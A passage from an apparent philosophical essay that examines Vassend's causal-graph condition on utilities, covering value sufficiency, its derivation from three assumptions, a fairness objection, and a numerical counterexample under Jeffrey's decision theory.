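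Vassend's revision rule seems most useful when a person has assigned value to a means or a proxy, such as the temperature of a power station's cooling water. After a new discovery, the causal graph shows which answers need revising.

### Missing effects and concern for fairness

The condition applies only if the graph includes every effect that any two attributes share, a requirement Vassend calls *value sufficiency*. If the doctor's graph left out adverse reactions, the value of the antibiotic would still depend on the risk factor, but nothing in the graph would explain why. Orange juice and a medicine may likewise seem independent until someone discovers the side effect. Vassend replies that every decision relies on a tentative assumption of this kind. That is a fair defence of acting on an incomplete graph, but because the assumption is tentative, an unexpected interaction in someone's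 answers may be a sign of a missing effect rather than a mistake.

Vassend also derives the condition from three assumptions:

1. Once an attribute's direct effects are fixed, its more distant effects don't change the value it adds.
2. Intervening on one attribute leaves utilities unchanged in any part of the graph that the intervention doesn't alter.
3. The value of an intervention doesn't depend on things it can't affect, once all its effects are fixed.

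The first assumption covers distant effects. The third covers everything that isn't an effect, and the second applies this result to the graph without the intervention. The contraction axiom then combines the results for distant effects and non-effects.

Vassend takes the second and third assumptions from *causal decision theory*, which holds that people should choose acts for what those acts cause. But causal decision theory is usually a rule about which probabilities to use when comparing acts, and it lets people assign any utilities to the outcomes. The third assumption restricts those utilities, so someone can accept causal decision theory and still reject the assumption.

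The city officials who care about fairness between districts might do so, because how much a death in one district matters to them depends on deaths in the other. If the two death counts have no shared effect, the condition requires the value of each count not to depend on the other. They can't add inequality to the graph as a shared effect, because the two counts determine it without causing it. They could put the interaction in the term for the ambulance plan that caused both counts, just as the antibiotic's term can record that relief partly makes up for a reaction. But they object to the unequal deaths, whatever plan led to them.

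It is also unclear what the utility of an incomplete description means. Vassend thinks it reasonable for the antibiotic to be worth less to a patient with the risk factor when the description leaves open whether there will be a reaction. This makes sense if the utility averages over whatever the description leaves out, as in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. But then the condition can fail. Suppose that taking the antibiotic in itself lowers utility by 5, a reaction lowers it by 30, and nothing else matters. Among patients without the risk factor, only the antibiotic causes reactions, so a patient who reacted must have taken it, and learning this leaves the utility at −35. Among those with the risk factor, suppose half the patients who react took no antibiotic. The average utility for a patient who reacted is then −32.5, and learning that this patient took the antibiotic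 lowers it to −35. The change therefore depends on the risk factor, even though the reaction is fixed.

Reference levels avoid this failure, but they would fix whether there is a reaction even when nobody mentions one, so the risk factor could never affect the value of the antibiotic.

Vassend claims only that rational decisions should often satisfy the condition, and leaves open how widely it applies. The theory also assumes a single known graph without cycles. A doctor who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the risk factor causes reactions has two graphs to consider, and the theory doesn't yet include a way to combine them.
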